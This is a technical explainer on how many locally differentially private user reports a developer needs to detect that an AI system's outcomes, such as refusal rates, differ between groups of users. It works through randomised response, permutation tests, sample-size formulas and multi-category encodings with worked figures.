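# How many locally private user reports it takes to detect that an AI system treats groups differently

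## What is being tested, and what does the auditor see?

A fairness audit of an AI system compares the system's outputs across groups of people, such as speakers of two languages. This requires data on what users received, which many users would rather not give the developer. With local differential privacy, each user's device adds random noise to its record before sending it. The noise protects the user's privacy but makes any difference between the groups harder to detect, so the developer needs more records than in an ordinary audit. Statisticians have largely worked out how many more, at least for idealised conditions.

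For example, a developer might want to know whether an assistant that runs on phones gives two language groups the same mix of outcomes. Each request ends in one of three ways: the assistant completes the task, fails at it, or refuses. The developer knows which group each phone belongs to, but the true outcome stays on the phone. Each phone sends the developer one randomised message, called a report.

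Differences of this kind occur and vary widely in size. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six vision-language models, which answer questions about images, refused to answer, broken down by the demographic group of the person pictured. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people. Four of the other models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, with gaps of one percentage point or less. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a chi-square test, a standard way to compare rates, on refusals of harmful prompts aimed at different groups. In both studies, the researchers chose the inputs and saw every answer. According to *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), an audit that relies on the auditor's own queries can overstate or understate the disparity unless those queries resemble those of the population the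 system serves. Reports from users' own phones come from the part of that population that agrees to send them.

### How a device randomises its report

Let x be the true outcome on a device and Z the report that the device sends. The randomisation satisfies ε-local differential privacy (LDP) if, for any two possible outcomes x and x′ and any set S of possible reports,

P(Z ∈ S | x) ≤ e^ε · P(Z ∈ S | x′).

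Changing the outcome can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 0 the report carries no information about the outcome. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. Larger values of ε mean less noise and less privacy. *What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) contains an early formal definition of this local model.

The simplest way to satisfy the inequality is randomised response. Suppose the report covers only whether the assistant refused. The phone sends the truth with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the opposite otherwise. With ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, it sends the truth three times in four, so it reports "refused" with probability 0.75 if the assistant refused and 0.25 if it did not. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which equals e^ε, the most that the definition allows. If the assistant refuses 9% of users, a developer who receives "refused" from one phone can raise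 the estimated probability of a refusal there from 9% to only about 23%.

The technique is older than differential privacy. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* (1965) for surveys on sensitive subjects, where people refuse to answer or give false answers. Each respondent spins a spinner out of the interviewer's sight. It points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise, and the respondent says only whether it points to their own group. Warner showed that the interviewer can still estimate each group's share without bias, but needs more respondents. For a true share of one half and p = 0.75, an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.05 takes about 400 respondents, compared with about 100 if everyone answered directly and honestly.

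In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise only to the results it releases. As NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* explains, this gives more accurate answers than the local model but does not protect the data if someone breaks into the server that holds it.

### The two hypotheses and the distance between them

The developer's question calls for a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. Let P be the distribution of outcomes in the first group and Q the distribution in the second. Kent, Berrett and Yu (2026), in *Locally Differentially Private Two-Sample Testing*, test the null hypothesis P = Q against the alternative that the distance between P and Q is at least ρ. A test has level α if the probability of a false alarm is at most α when P = Q. Its power is 1 − β, where β is the probability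 of missing a gap that exists. Common choices are α = 0.05 and β = 0.2.

The test needs a threshold ρ because no finite number of reports can reliably reveal an arbitrarily small difference. If the gap is between zero and ρ, the test may raise an alarm, but the theory doesn't guarantee any power to detect it. Deciding how large a gap matters is as much a policy question as a statistical one.

The literature defines "distance" in two ways. The L1 gap is the sum of the absolute differences between the two groups' probabilities. The L2 gap is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the assistant treats the two groups as follows.

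| Outcome | First group | Second group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Failed | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Refused | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The L1 gap is 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.12. The L2 gap is √(0.0036 + 0.0004 + 0.0016), or about 0.075. The L1 gap is easier to interpret. Kim (2026) notes in *Sharp Minimax Rates for Smooth Two-Sample Testing under Central Differential Privacy* that it equals twice the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. Here the largest difference is six percentage points, in the probability that the task is completed.

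The two measures can differ widely when there are many categories. If each of 100 types of output differs between the groups by 0.0012, the L1 gap is still 0.12, but the L2 gap falls to 0.012. A test that reliably detects L2 gaps of 0.075 could miss this difference, although it moves as much probability as the difference in the first example. A claim about detectable gaps therefore means little unless it specifies the distance. *Minimax Optimal Two-Sample Testing under Local Differential Privacy* (Mun, Kwak and Kim, 2025) uses L2, partly because the L1 distance has no natural unbiased estimator. Kent and colleagues treat both.

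The auditor sees neither column of the table. With randomised response at ε = ln 3, the expected share of reports marked "refused" is 27.5% for the group with a 5% refusal rate and 29.5% for the group with a 9% rate. The randomisation halves the gap from four percentage points to two and adds a large amount of noise.

### What a separation rate promises

The central quantity in the theory is the minimax separation rate. With the number of reports, ε, α and β fixed, it is the smallest distance ρ for which some combination of a permitted randomiser and a test of level α misses with probability at most β for every pair of distributions at least ρ apart. The rate describes how the best method performs on the hardest pair of distributions, so a developer who knows in advance what form the gap will take, for example that only refusals could differ, may need fewer reports.

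Theorems usually give this quantity only up to a constant factor. For outputs in a fixed number of categories k, and for small ε, the result of Mun and colleagues in L2 distance has the form

ρ ≈ C / (ε√n₁),

where n₁ is the number of reports from the smaller group and C depends on α, β and k. Without privacy the corresponding rate is a constant divided by √n₁, so the noise acts roughly as if it had cut the sample from n₁ reports to n₁ε². The size of the larger group affects only the constant.

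Turning a rate into a sample size means solving for n₁. Kim defines the required sample size as the smallest one at which the detectable gap falls to the target or below it. Applied to the formula above, this gives

n₁ ≈ C² / (ε²ρ²).

Halving the gap that the developer wants to detect quadruples the number of reports, and so does halving ε.

The number of reports needed depends heavily on the constant C, whose value is unknown. For the assistant, with ε = 1 and an L2 gap of 0.075, the quantity 1/(ε²ρ²) is about 179. The smaller group would have to supply about 1,600 reports if C were 3, and about 17,900 if C were 10. Mun and colleagues prove that suitable constants exist but do not give their values. For randomisation rules fixed in advance, the upper bound of Kent and colleagues contains an additional factor of [log(1/(αβ))]², which is about 21 at α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Taken at face value,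 this factor would multiply n₁ by about 450, but their lower bound does not contain it. A rate is therefore a poor basis for calculating an absolute number of reports, though it works well for extrapolating from a known one. If simulations showed that 20,000 reports suffice at ε = 1, a developer could expect to need around 80,000 at ε = 0.5.

### Setting the alarm threshold by permutation

After computing a measure of the difference between the groups' reports, the developer must decide how large a value is too large. The developer can't set this threshold in the usual way, by simulating the measure under the null hypothesis, because that hypothesis is only that the groups share a distribution, and the developer doesn't know which one. Mathematical inequalities can supply a threshold, but Kent and colleagues observe that such thresholds tend to rely on conservative constants, which reduces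 the test's power. Like Mun and colleagues, they use a permutation test, which computes the threshold from the reports themselves. For reports of "refused" or "not refused", the test works as follows.

1. Compute the absolute difference between the two groups' shares of "refused" reports. Call it T.
2. Pool all the reports and reassign the group labels at random, keeping the sizes of the groups as they were.
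3. Compute the same difference for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are B shuffled values.
5. Count the shuffled values that are at least as large as T, add one, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.
6. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at most α.

If 30 of B = 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as T, the p-value is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.031, and a test at level 0.05 raises an alarm. For three or more categories, the test replaces the difference in shares with a statistic that compares the similarity of two reports from the same group with that of two reports from different groups. The shuffling stays the same.

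Under the null hypothesis, both groups have the same distribution of outcomes. If every device also applies the same randomiser, every assignment of labels to reports is equally likely, and T is one more draw from the shuffled values. The false-alarm rate therefore stays at or below α for any number of users and any amount of privacy noise, without a large-sample approximation. Power requires enough shuffles as well as enough reports. Kent and colleagues' guarantee requires B to be at least 4/(αβ) − 1, or 399 at α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, regardless of the number of users.

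Shuffling the reports also does not weaken users' privacy, because the devices have already randomised them. Under the post-processing property of differential privacy, no computation on such reports can weaken their protection unless it uses the raw data again. The developer can therefore shuffle them any number of times without revealing more about a user than the original report did. This guarantee does not cover shuffling in the central model, where the trusted party shuffles raw records. In Kim's central test, that party must add random noise to the observed statistic and to the statistic from each shuffle before comparing them.

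### What the standard theorems assume

The guarantees for reports collected under rules fixed in advance rest on five conditions.

- Users are independent. One user's outcome carries no information about another's, beyond what the group's distribution already implies.
- Each user contributes one outcome and sends one report. If a phone handles many requests, it has to pick one of them, for instance at random. Canonne, Gentle and Singhal (2026), in *Uniformity Testing Under User-Level Local Privacy*, study the case in which each user holds a whole batch of data points and the same ε must cover the entire batch, and they describe it as significantly more challenging.
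- Each group has one distribution, which stays put while the reports come in. Users within a group may still differ from each other. If the developer samples them at random, one outcome from each is a draw from the group's overall mix.
- Every device uses the same randomiser. Mun and colleagues impose this condition to keep the permutation test valid, because with a true refusal rate of 9% in both groups, a setting of ε = 1 in one and ε = 2 in the other would produce about 31% and 19% "refused" reports.
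- The developer knows the group label of every report, and the labels are correct. The privacy guarantee then covers the outcome on the phone and leaves the user's group in plain view.

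## How many reports does a gap in a single rate need?

For a yes/no outcome such as refusal, a short calculation gives the number of reports needed if the developer knows the group labels and every phone uses randomised response with the same ε. The developer then doesn't have to rely on rates with unknown constants.

### From the noise to a sample size

Waudby-Smith, Wu and Ramdas (2022), in *Nonparametric extensions of randomized response for private confidence sets*, describe randomised response in a way that simplifies the calculation. With probability r the phone reports the truth, and otherwise it reports the result of a fair coin toss. This matches the earlier description when

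r = (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

At ε = 1, r is 0.46, so slightly more than half of the reports are coin tosses.

If the assistant refuses a share p of a group's users, the expected share of "refused" reports from that group is q = rp + (1 − r)/2. The coin tosses add (1 − r)/2 to both groups' shares, so subtracting one share from the other leaves r(p₁ − p₂), and the gap shrinks to r times its true size. The variance of a single report, q(1 − q), moves towards 0.25, the variance of a fair coin toss.

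Suppose each group sends n₁ reports. The difference between the two shares of "refused" reports then has a standard error of √([q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)]/n₁). A two-sided test at level α raises an alarm when the observed difference exceeds z₁₋α/₂ standard errors, where z₁₋α/₂ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α/2. *Privacy-Robust Incrementality Measurement for Advertising Systems under Signal Loss* (2026) gives the usual rule for power: the true difference must exceed the alarm threshold by another z₁₋β standard errors. Solving for n₁ gives

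n₁ = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² · [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / [r²(p₁ − p₂)²].

For a level of 5% and a power of 80%, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85.

With refusal rates of 5% and 6% and ε = 1, the expected shares of "refused" reports are 29.20% and 29.67%, so the gap shrinks from one percentage point to 0.46 points. The variances, 0.207 and 0.209, add up to about 0.415. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.415 / 0.0046², or about 153,000 reports from each group. With exact data, the variances would add up to only 0.104 and the gap would stay at one point, so about 8,200 users per group would be enough.

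The table gives the number of reports per group for this pair of rates and for two others that are also one point apart.

| ε | r | 1% and 2% | 5% and 6% | 50% and 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 1 | 2,300 | 8,200 | 39,200 |
| 8 | 0.999 | 2,400 | 8,200 | 39,300 |
| 4 | 0.964 | 5,300 | 11,100 | 42,200 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 30,700 | 36,600 | 67,700 |
| 1 | 0.462 | 147,000 | 153,000 | 184,000 |
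| 0.5 | 0.245 | 617,000 | 623,000 | 654,000 |

Far fewer reports are needed to detect the gap in the earlier example, where the assistant refused 5% of one group and 9% of the other. At ε = ln 3, detecting it takes about 8,000 reports per group, compared with about 635 without privacy.

These figures use a normal approximation, but at such sample sizes the permutation test has nearly the same power. The approximation works because each report is still a yes or no. Jung and Kwak (2024), in *Highly private large-sample tests for contingency tables*, show that when substantial Gaussian noise is added to the counts in a table, rather than to individual reports, the chi-square statistic no longer follows its usual distribution.

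The developer can estimate the size of the gap by dividing the difference in reported shares by r. The estimate is rough because the formula gives only enough reports to detect the gap. With 153,000 reports per group, ε = 1 and a true gap of one percentage point, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 points.

### Why rare outcomes cost the most

Without privacy, a gap of a given size takes fewer users to detect when the outcome is rare. If the assistant refuses 1% of users, nearly every record is "not refused", so the variance of a record is only 0.0099, compared with 0.25 at a refusal rate of 50%. Detecting the difference between 1% and 2% therefore takes about one seventeenth of the users needed to detect the difference between 50% and 51%.

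Randomisation removes most of this advantage. At ε = 1, a group with no refusals would still produce about 27% "refused" reports, and the chance variation in those false reports hides the few real ones. The variance of a report is about 0.20 at a refusal rate of 1% and 0.25 at a rate of 50%, so the three pairs of rates need similar numbers of reports. Compared with the number needed without randomisation, this is about 63 times as many for the rarest pair, 19 times for the middle pair and 5 times for the most common.

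The penalty keeps growing as the outcome becomes rarer. Detecting a rise in the refusal rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 users per group with exact data and about 14.5 million at ε = 1. Although the rate doubles, the number of users needed under strong local privacy depends almost entirely on the absolute gap, which is only 0.1 percentage points. This matters for audits of refusals because most of the models in the VISTA study rarely refused.

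A better randomiser would not solve the problem. When a single rate p is estimated from exact data, the mean squared error of the sample average is p(1 − p)/n, which becomes small for rare outcomes. Duchi and Ruan proved in *The Right Complexity Measure in Locally Private Estimation* (2018) that under local privacy the error is at least a constant divided by nε², whatever the value of p. The bound holds even if each user's randomisation rule depends on earlier reports, and it holds for some weaker definitions of privacy. Randomised response reaches it, up to a constant factor, when ε is not too large. *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) reports that Kairouz and colleagues proved in 2014 that randomised response is the most informative ε-LDP method for a yes/no attribute.

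A larger ε helps, and rarer outcomes need a larger ε. At ε = 4, the phone reports the opposite of the truth 1.8% of the time. If the true refusal rate is 5%, genuine "refused" reports outnumber false ones by almost three to one, but if it is 1%, the false ones outnumber the genuine ones. *Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Local Differential Privacy and Communication Constraints* (Pensia, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) derives a threshold for ε above which privacy increases the required sample size by at most a constant factor. In its formula, e^ε at the threshold is proportional to 1/p for a small gap around a low rate p.

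That result concerns an easier task, deciding which of two known rates produced the reports. The lower bound still applies to the audit, because a developer who knew one group's rate could simulate that group's reports and use the two-sample test to compare them with the other group's real reports. A two-sample test that needed far fewer reports than the bound allows would therefore contradict the bound.

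### Smaller gaps and stronger privacy

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of reports needed, as the general theory predicts. At ε = 1, telling a rate of 5% from one of 5.5% takes about 609,000 reports per group, compared with 153,000 for telling 5% from 6%. With exact data, the number rises from 8,200 to 31,200, which is slightly less than fourfold because a 5.5% rate has a lower variance than a 6% rate.

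The same rule for halving ε holds only when ε is small. In that case r is close to ε/2 and the variance of each report is close to 0.25. The formula for a level of 5% and a power of 80% then simplifies to

n₁ ≈ 15.7 / [ε²(p₁ − p₂)²],

which is the general formula from the previous section with C ≈ 5.6, since the L2 gap for a yes/no outcome is √2 times the difference in rates. With more output categories, the constant also grows with k.

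The small-ε approximation, in which the number of reports is proportional to 1/ε², fails at larger ε. For rates of 5% and 6%, lowering ε from 8 to 4 increases the number of reports by only 36%, while lowering it from 4 to 2 multiplies the number by 3.3. For rates of 1% and 2%, lowering ε from 4 to 2 multiplies it by 5.8, more than the fourfold increase the approximation would give. Pensia and colleagues' theorem explains this pattern. Between ε = 1 and the threshold above which privacy adds little to the required sample size, that size is proportional to 1/e^ε, which changes faster than 1/ε² once ε is above 2. A developer's choice between ε = 2 and ε = 4 for a rare outcome therefore affects the number of reports much more than a choice between 4 and 8 for a common one.

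### The mean of a bounded score

Some audits compare averages, such as the mean helpfulness score from 0 to 10 or the mean number of times a person uses a feature. *Comparing Population Means under Local Differential Privacy* (Ding, Nori and colleagues, 2018) reduces this problem to the yes/no case. The device rounds a score x between 0 and m to one bit, which is 1 with probability x/m and 0 otherwise, and then applies randomised response to that bit. The expected share of ones is r(μ/m) + (1 − r)/2, where μ is the group's mean score. The sample-size formula therefore still holds, with μ/m in place of the refusal rate.

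Rounding scores to one bit can multiply the number of reports needed by more than the privacy noise does. Suppose two groups have mean scores of 7.0 and 6.9 out of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. A test on exact scores needs about 1,600 users per group. Rounding each score to one bit, without privacy noise, raises this to about 33,000, because a bit that is 1 about 70% of the time varies much more than the original scores. Randomised response at ε = 1 then raises it to about 178,000.

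Ding and colleagues tested two methods on data from 20 million users, each with a usage counter between 0 and 15,000. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times at a 5% significance level. The first method was meant to reconstruct the ordinary t-test, the standard comparison of two means. This requires an estimate of the variance, so each device sends a second randomised bit based on the square of its counter, and the two bits share the privacy budget. The variance estimates were so noisy that the false-alarm rate rose far above 5%, even with a total ε of 5. The second method applies a t-test directly to the randomised bits, and its false-alarm rate stayed close to 5%.

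They also measured power, partly on a real difference of 60 units (0.4% of the counter's range) between two countries. At ε = 5, the second method needed roughly three times as many users as a t-test on exact values to reach 80% power. A device flips its bit less than 1% of the time at that setting, so the need for extra users plausibly comes in large part from the rounding.

For planning, Ding and colleagues give a one-sided version of the sample-size formula that sets each report's variance to its maximum of 0.25. For the 60-unit difference, it gives about 198,000 users per group at ε = 5 and about 905,000 at ε = 1. In their experiments, samples of the calculated size always reached the required power. A developer who doesn't know the base rate can use the same simplification for a refusal audit. For a two-sided test, it gives n₁ ≈ 3.92/[r²(p₁ − p₂)²], or about 184,000 users per group for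 a one-point gap at ε = 1.

If some users are willing to send exact values, the test needs fewer reports. Ding and colleagues rescale the randomised bits so they can be averaged with the exact values. When half of the users required privacy at ε = 1, the test needed about half as many users as when all of them required it.

A test of means can miss differences that matter. Mun and colleagues say the methods of Ding and Waudby-Smith mainly concern differences in location, meaning shifts in the average. Suppose everyone in one group gives an assistant a score of 5, while in the other group half the users give it 0 and half give it 10. The one-bit reports from the two groups have exactly the same distribution, so no number of them will reveal the difference.

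### Intervals, and watching the reports as they arrive

Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct confidence intervals for a mean, which show how large a gap could be as well as whether one exists. Their method extends randomised response to any bounded value. The simplest version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to be from its expectation. This version is valid at every sample size and, unlike the permutation test, lets users choose different values of ε.

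Privacy widens these intervals by a factor of 1/r, which is 1.31 at ε = 2 and 1.04 at ε = 4. Waudby-Smith and colleagues conclude that at ε = 4 and above the intervals are nearly indistinguishable from the non-private ones. That comparison understates how many more reports privacy requires when outcomes are rare. A factor of 1.31 in width means 1.7 times as many reports, but the table shows about 4.5 times as many at ε = 2 for rates of 5% and 6%. The two figures differ because Hoeffding's inequality assumes the largest possible variance even for exact data, so the non-private intervals don't get narrower when the outcome is rare. Waudby-Smith and colleagues also offer intervals that adapt to the variance, but these need reports with more than two possible values, which lowers r for the same ε.

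The sample sizes so far assume the developer chooses n₁ in advance and tests once. A developer may prefer to check a dashboard every day. But running a 5% test each day and stopping at the first alarm raises the false alarm rate far above 5%, and if the checks continue indefinitely, a false alarm is almost certain.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues address this with confidence sequences. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen beforehand. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after each report, with at least a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the interval after every report and stop at any time, for any reason, without raising the false-alarm rate above 5%.

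This freedom makes the intervals only moderately wider than a single Hoeffding interval. The developer chooses in advance the sample size at which the sequence should be tightest. For a 95% guarantee, the sequence is about 12% wider at that size than an interval designed for a single look, about 19% wider at ten times that size, and about 42% wider at one tenth of it.

For two groups, the developer can run one 97.5% sequence for each group and raise an alarm when the two intervals stop overlapping. With rates of 5% and 6% and ε = 1, this takes about 684,000 reports per group for 80% power, if the sequences are tightest at that point. Applying the same rule once, with ordinary Hoeffding intervals, takes about 575,000. Most of the increase over the 153,000 in the table therefore comes from the cautious intervals and the requirement that they separate completely, and only a small part comes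 from continuous monitoring. A developer who can check on a fixed schedule needs fewer reports. Ten planned looks, each at a level of 0.5%, keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below about 5% and need about 259,000 reports per group for 80% power at the last look.

One version of the confidence sequence also allows the underlying rate to change. It covers the average rate so far, so it can be slow to reflect a recent change. In a simulated experiment by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the average difference between two treatments turned positive at the 618th subject, and the method detected this at the 1,654th. That experiment randomised both the treatment label and the outcome, which gives more privacy than an audit with known groups requires.

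Many sequential tests of this kind use e-values, which measure evidence against the null hypothesis. When there is no gap, an e-value averages at most 1, so a value of 20 or more justifies an alarm at the 5% level. The developer can calculate e-values from randomised reports without adding further noise. *Differentially Private E-Values* (2025) covers calculations that use sensitive data directly, and adds noise in a way that keeps the result a valid e-value. Jacobsen, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Differentially Private Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, establish how soon any private sequential test of this type can stop when comparing two specified distributions.

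## How does the number grow with the number of output categories?

Many audits record outcomes with more than two categories, such as which of 40 topics an assistant suggests or which of 100 products it recommends. Two groups can receive noticeably different mixes even though no single category differs by much, and the developer usually doesn't know in advance which categories to watch. The required number of users grows slowly with the number of categories when there is no privacy, but much faster under local privacy.

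### The rates and the sample sizes they imply

Suppose the developer fixes every phone's randomisation rule in advance. Mun and colleagues proved that the smallest detectable L2 gap is then of order k^(1/4)/√(n₁ε²). Kent and colleagues obtained the same L2 rate for ε up to 1, and showed that the smallest detectable L1 gap is of order k^(3/4)/√(n₁ε²). Rules that adapt to earlier reports weaken the dependence on k.

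Solving these expressions for n₁ gives the number of reports needed to detect a gap of size ρ, up to a constant. The non-private column uses rates for groups of equal size, which Kent and colleagues collected from earlier work.

| Distance | Without privacy | With local privacy |
|---|---|---|
| L2 gap of ρ | 1/ρ² | √k/(ε²ρ²) |
| L1 gap of ρ | the larger of √k/ρ² and k^(2/3)/ρ^(4/3) | k^(3/2)/(ε²ρ²) |

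For a given L1 gap, the L2 gap is smallest when the L1 gap is spread evenly over all k categories. A test that can detect the evenly spread gap can therefore detect any other gap of the same L1 size. This smallest L2 gap equals the L1 gap divided by √k, and substituting it into the private L2 formula gives the private L1 formula.

For k = 100, an L1 gap of 0.1 and ε = 1, the private formula gives 1,000/0.01, or 100,000 reports from each group. Without privacy, the figure is 10/0.01, or 1,000. Doubling the number of categories multiplies the private figure by 2.8 and the non-private one by 1.4. These figures leave out the constants, which are substantial.

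### How the test works

Both teams use unary encoding. The phone writes its category as a row of k entries, all 0 except for a single 1. For the assistant with three outcomes, "completed" becomes 100, "failed" becomes 010 and "refused" becomes 001. The phone then flips each entry independently with probability 1/(e^(ε/2) + 1), which is about 38% at ε = 1, and sends the row. The exponent is ε/2 because changing the category alters two entries. Each can change the probability of a report by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so together they change it by a factor of at most e^ε. Google built this method into its Chrome browser under the name RAPPOR.

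A single report reveals very little. With 100 categories and ε = 1, the average report contains 38 ones, and there is a 38% chance that the true category isn't marked with a one.

To compare the groups, the developer measures how similar pairs of reports are. The similarity of two rows is the number of positions in which both have a one. Write Y for reports from the first group and Z for reports from the second. The test statistic is

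U = (average similarity of two different Y reports) + (average similarity of two different Z reports) − 2 × (average similarity of a Y report and a Z report).

If the groups have the same distribution, a pair from one group is on average as similar as a pair from different groups, and U averages zero. If they differ, pairs within a group are more alike. A statistic that averages over pairs like this is called a U-statistic. The developer can compute it from the total for each position and the number of ones in each report, without looping over every pair.

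The expected value of U follows from the expected value of one entry. If a category has probability p, the expected entry is sp plus a constant, where

s = (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1).

The constant is the same in both groups and cancels, so the expected difference between a Y report and a Z report is s times the true difference. U combines two independent copies of this difference, which gives

E[U] = s² × (L2 gap)².

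The derivation in Mun and colleagues' paper confirms that the factor is s², although Kent and colleagues write it as s. At ε = 1, s is 0.245 and s² is 0.060, so the expected value of U is 6% of the squared L2 gap.

As with a single rate, a permutation test sets the alarm threshold for U. Mun and colleagues compared permutation thresholds with thresholds from large-sample theory. They simulated two identical groups with k = 500, ε = 0.1 and between 500 and 1,500 reports each, once with equally likely categories and once with a few common categories and many rare ones. The permutation test with Laplace noise kept the false-alarm rate at the chosen level. Two chi-square tests with large-sample thresholds raised too many false alarms at some levels and too few at others.

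### Where the dependence on k comes from

The extra reports are needed to overcome noise from entries that carry almost no information. Under strong privacy, each of the k entries is close to a fair coin toss, whether or not its category ever occurs. Each adds to the variance of U, so the standard deviation of U is proportional to √k/n₁. The expected value of U is about ε²/16 times the squared L2 gap, because s is close to ε/4 when ε is small. The test works once the expected value is large enough relative to the standard deviation, which happens when the squared gap is of order √k/(n₁ε²).

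To turn this argument into a proof, Mun and colleagues use a result that guarantees the power of a permutation test from the mean and variance of the statistic, so they don't have to analyze the shuffled values. Most of the proof is spent bounding the variance, because the entries of a row are slightly dependent. A phone has only one true category, so a 1 in one position makes a 1 elsewhere a little less likely.

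Showing that no method can avoid the dependence on k requires a lower bound. As with a single rate, this bound comes from one-sample testing, an easier problem in which the developer already knows one of the two distributions.

Lam-Weil, Laurent and Loubes (2020), in *Minimax optimal goodness-of-fit testing for densities and multinomials*, proved the one-sample bound for a uniform known distribution. For any given randomiser, they construct alternatives that it hides well:

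1. They find patterns of change in the k probabilities that the randomiser transmits weakly. The privacy condition limits how much it can transmit in total, so it can't transmit every pattern well.
2. They add these patterns to the uniform distribution with random signs, which produces many possible alternatives at a known L2 distance.
3. They show that, with too few reports, the reports from a randomly chosen alternative have almost the same distribution as reports from the uniform one. Any test must then often miss the gap or often raise false alarms.

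The upper and lower bounds for L2 gaps don't match across the full range. Probabilities can't be negative, so the lower-bound construction only produces L2 gaps up to about 1/√(k log k), which is 0.047 at k = 100. An L1 gap of 0.1 spread evenly over 100 categories is an L2 gap of 0.01, well within that range. For larger L2 gaps, such as a big difference confined to a few of many categories, the proof doesn't establish that the factor √k is necessary. Kent and colleagues call this an open problem carried over from one-sample testing. Their L1 bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

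Kent and colleagues also checked the exponents by simulation. For different numbers of categories, k, they found the gap that the test misses half the time with 1,000 reports in each group. This gap grew with k approximately as predicted.

### How large the constant is

Mun and colleagues measured power in three settings. In each, the first group's categories alternate between slightly more and slightly less likely than 1/k, and the second group has the opposite pattern. The gaps between the groups follow from the probabilities they chose. They ran every test 2,000 times at a 5% significance level, with 999 shuffles and ε at 0.5, 1 and 2.

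| Categories | Probabilities in each group | L1 gap | L2 gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.21 and 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.01 and 0.04 | 1.2 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 0.0005 and 0.0045 | 1.6 | 0.08 |

These differences are very large for an audit. An L1 gap cannot exceed 2, and the assistant that refused one group almost twice as often as the other had a gap of 0.12. At k = 40, half of the categories are four times as likely in one group as in the other. The power curves are useful for comparing methods, but a developer who took a sample size from them would collect far too few reports.

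A normal approximation to U gives figures for other gaps, using only the mean of U and its variance with and without a gap. One example is the setting with 40 categories and ε = 1.

1. Each category differs by 0.03, so the squared L2 gap is 40 × 0.03², or 0.036. The expected value of U is 0.060 × 0.036, or 0.00216.
2. The variance of a single entry, v, is about 0.2365. Nearly all of it comes from the random flips.
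3. Without a gap, the standard deviation of U is v√(8k)/n₁, or 4.23/n₁.
4. With a gap, the variance of U gains a further term, 8v × E[U]/n₁, or 0.0041/n₁.
5. A gap of any shape makes U larger, so a test at the 5% level raises an alarm when U exceeds 1.645 of the standard deviations in step 3. For 80% power, the expected value of U must exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard deviations, this time with the extra variance from step 4.

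The solution is about 5,700 reports per group. At that size the two standard deviations are 0.00074 and 0.00113, and 1.645 × 0.00074 + 0.84 × 0.00113 is 0.0022, which matches the expected value of U. The distribution of U is somewhat skewed, and using a chi-square distribution instead of a normal one to account for this raises the answer to about 6,000. Mun and colleagues' simulations for this setting extend to 30,000 reports per group, so they cover this range.

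If the L1 gap is instead 0.1, still spread evenly over 40 categories, it is 12 times smaller, so the test needs 144 times as many reports, or about 820,000 per group. The next table applies the same approximation to an L1 gap of 0.1 with other values of k and ε, assuming the categories are about equally likely.

| ε | 40 categories | 100 categories | 400 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 5,200 | 7,800 | 14,900 |
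| 4 | 43,000 | 150,000 | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 198,000 | 730,000 | 5.5 million |
| 1 | 820,000 | 3.1 million | 23 million |
| 0.5 | 3.3 million | 12.5 million | 95 million |

For 100 categories and ε = 1, the rate alone gave 100,000 reports, about 30 times too few. Without privacy, the rate gave 1,000, about 8 times too few. Privacy therefore multiplies the number of reports needed by nearly 400, compared with the factor of 100 calculated from the rates alone. For small ε and evenly distributed outputs, the factor is about 4k/ε².

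The number of reports needed depends on how the gap is distributed across categories as well as on its total size. If the same L1 gap of 0.1 is confined to two of the 100 categories, each differing by 0.05, the squared L2 gap is 50 times larger than with an even spread, and the test needs about 62,000 reports per group. An even spread requires the most reports, so a developer who doesn't know how the difference will be distributed has to plan for that case.

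A developer who knows in advance what form the difference takes needs even fewer reports. In the example with 40 categories and an evenly spread L1 gap of 0.1, if the developer correctly guesses which 20 categories are more common in the first group, each phone can report one randomised bit for whether its category is among those 20. The groups differ by five percentage points on this question, so the yes/no formula gives about 7,300 reports per group instead of 820,000. But a bad guess can shrink or hide the gap, because differences in opposite directions cancel when categories are merged. A developer could reasonably use a few broad categories chosen for substantive reasons, such as "refused for safety" and "refused for lack of ability", and accept that some differences within them will go unnoticed.

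### Which randomiser needs the fewest reports

An alternative to unary encoding is generalised randomised response, in which the phone sends a single category. It sends the true category with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). With two categories, this is ordinary randomised response. In Mun and colleagues' simulations, generalised randomised response had the highest power of all the methods with k = 4 categories, but unary encoding had the highest at k = 40 and k = 400.

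This is because a phone using generalised randomised response rarely sends the true category when there are many to choose from. At ε = 1 it sends the true category 48% of the time if there are 4 categories, but only 2.7% of the time if there are 100. The difference between the groups is multiplied by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + k − 1), which approaches zero as k grows. Under unary encoding the corresponding factor, s, doesn't depend on k. Generalised randomised response has an advantage when k is small, because each report contains exactly one category.

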